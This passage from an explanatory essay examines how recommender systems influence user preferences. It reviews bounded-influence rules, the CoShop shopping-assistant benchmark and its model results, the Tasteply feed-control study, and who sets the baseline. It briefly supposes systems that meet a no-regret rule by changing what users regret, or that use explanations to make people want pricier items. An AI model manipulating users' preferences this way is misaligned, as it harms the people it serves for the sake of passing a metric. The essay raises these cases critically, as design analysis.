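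| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The gradual change breaks the rule in week 7, while the sudden one never does. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap per step as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far Ines is from the baseline. Capping the weekly increase in that distance would fix this. The total also counts a lasting shift again every week, so any lasting change eventually uses up the budget, even one Ines is glad of, such as her love of opera.

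The rule can also miss influence because it compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to make Ines love war films or hate them, her expected taste may match the baseline exactly, even though the feed is certain to change her taste.

Kanwal and Tran would also forbid a system from making the beliefs behind a user's preferences less accurate, and would require it to keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain. Another of their rules requires that she not regret the outcome at the end of the period. Because this rule serves her later preferences, a system could satisfy it by changing what she regrets. The limits on influence offer some protection against this if they are set well, but Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of both limits, the measure of distance and the baseline.

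### Helping people work out what they want

These proposals mostly start from preferences a person already has, but a recommender could also help her form preferences where she has none. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. She can state her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), asking her about it will not help.

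Their user model, COPREF, divides a product's features into three kinds. People can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need examples before they can judge experience features, and an explanation before they can judge credence features. The division varies from person to person.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The help enabled people to answer, but the experiments on context effects suggest that they would sometimes have answered differently after seeing different examples.

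The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. An AI assistant talks to a shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and writes a report that recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. Each shopper has a target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and team accuracy is the share of cases in which the shopper picks it. So the assistant must find the target and teach her enough to recognise it.

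| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The better models had more trouble with the conversation than with the search. When claude-sonnet-4.6 received the shopper's complete preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time, compared with a team accuracy of 27.6% after a conversation. No model helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences in any category. The models asked many questions, but none offered technical explanations unprompted, and gpt-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, gpt-4.1-mini's average team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

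Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark. The software that read the assistants' messages interpreted only 74% of their questions correctly, so shoppers may have missed some of the help the assistants offered. Newer models may also do better.

A more basic limitation is that COPREF assumes a preference never changes once the shopper has formed it. The target also exists before the conversation starts and determines what the shopper will prefer on every feature. The assistant can affect which of these inherent preferences she discovers, but it can't change them. CoShop can therefore test whether an assistant teaches well, but it cannot detect one that uses its explanations to make people want more expensive boots.

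*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) gives users more direct control over their feeds on the social network Bluesky. It displays a person's interests as points on a map, and she changes her feed by moving among them. A slider sets how much her general taste counts. In an exploratory study, five researchers in human-computer interaction each used the system for 15 minutes. One recalled that an ordinary feed had kept showing a niche subject after a brief look at it, and liked being able to decide how often it appeared. Another could hardly tell nearby positions on the map apart. The study suggests that people can use such controls, but it was too small and short to show whether the controls protect anyone from unwanted influence. Tasteply draws its first map from posts that people liked in earlier feeds, although users can revise it.

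### What designers must still predict, and who chooses the baseline

None of these designs does without prediction. Some need forecasts that are harder to check than a forecast of tonight's rating.

| Design | What it has to predict | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Only influence that every self accepts | How each self Ines might become would judge a policy | What counts as doing nothing |
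| Asking for meta-preferences | How an item would change her taste | When to ask, and in what words |
| Bounded influence | Her taste with the recommender and on the baseline | The baseline, the distance measure and the limits |
| Helping her form preferences | Which features she cannot yet judge, and what would help | Which examples and explanations to give |
| A map she controls | Which posts fit the mix she has set | How to group her interests at first |

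The choice of baseline can decide whether a recommender passes. Suppose Ines's liking for reality shows is 7 out of 10 with the current feed, but would have been 6 with a list of the most popular programmes and 3 with a list chosen by editors. The gap is 1 point on the first baseline and 4 on the second, so if the cap is 2 points, the feed passes on the first and fails on the second. If the company used last month's version of its own feed as the baseline, the gap might be close to zero.

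Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a human tutor might be the baseline for an educational one. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because staying close to that baseline would preserve the harm.

At present, the company that runs a recommender would normally choose the baseline, and it has an interest in one that makes its influence look small. An outside body could set a baseline for a whole industry, but a single baseline would not suit everyone. Users could choose their own, though someone who chooses after a year of recommendations may already have come to prefer what the site showed her. It would be better to ask her when she joins and let her reconsider later.

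Whoever chooses the baseline, the company could measure the average gap by giving the baseline feed to a random group of users. As with persuasion, it could only forecast the gap for Ines herself.
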